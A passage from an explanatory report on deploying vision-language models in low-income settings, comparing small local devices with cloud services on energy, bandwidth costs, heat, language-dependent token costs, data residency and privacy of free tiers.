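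The Jetson answers the same questions in 5.6 seconds instead of 9.7. It uses less energy than the Pi for answers shorter than about 40 tokens and more for longer ones. But it draws 5.7 watts when idle, so on a battery it suits steady work better than occasional questions.

### Poor connections, unreliable power and private data

In low-income settings, uploading video may cost more than having a model process it. At 4 megabits a second, the rate of an ordinary monitoring camera, 100 hours of video comes to 180 gigabytes. Wherever data costs more than about 66 cents a gigabyte, uploading that much would cost more than the $118 Gemini bill. A cheap computer at the site could select and shrink the frames first. At 30 kilobytes a frame, the same 100 hours would come to about 11 gigabytes at one frame a second, or about 2 gigabytes at one frame every five seconds.

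Small devices are easier to run where the power supply is unreliable. An always-on Pi needs about 100 watt-hours a day, which a 30-watt solar panel can supply in four hours of full sun if losses are small. An idle A100 needs 1,900 watt-hours a day, not counting its server. Heat is another concern. In Liao and colleagues' tests at about 20 °C, the Pi with its add-on settled at 53 to 55 °C. In a room at 40 °C it might reach about 75 °C, still below the limit of roughly 85 °C. A Pi without the add-on would overheat sooner in a room that hot than it did in the test.

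The language of a document affects both cost and accuracy. An image takes the same number of visual tokens whatever language appears in it, but models often split text in less common languages into more tokens, which makes the answer more expensive. OpenAI warns that its models may do worse on images with text in non-Latin alphabets, such as Japanese and Korean. Models are likely to do even worse on languages with much less training data. A ministry that wants to digitise records in Amharic or Khmer would need to test samples first, and correcting the errors could cost more than the tokens.

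Some organizations can't let their data leave the building or the country. OpenAI charges 10% more to process data within a chosen region, and only offers this in the regions it supports. Google Cloud's non-global rate is also 10% above its global rate. Neither option helps a clinic that must keep its records on its own computers, or within a country that has no supported region.

Google lets customers use the fast Gemini model for free, but it uses what they send to improve its products, which it does not do for paying customers. An organisation that can't pay would therefore be letting Google use its documents this way, and these could include patient records or identity papers.

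An open-weight model on a local device avoids both problems but gives weaker answers. The arrangement that Rauf and colleagues tested could be a compromise, because the small local model could keep the images and send only its text descriptions to the provider. For medical records, though, a written description of a patient can be as sensitive as the picture.
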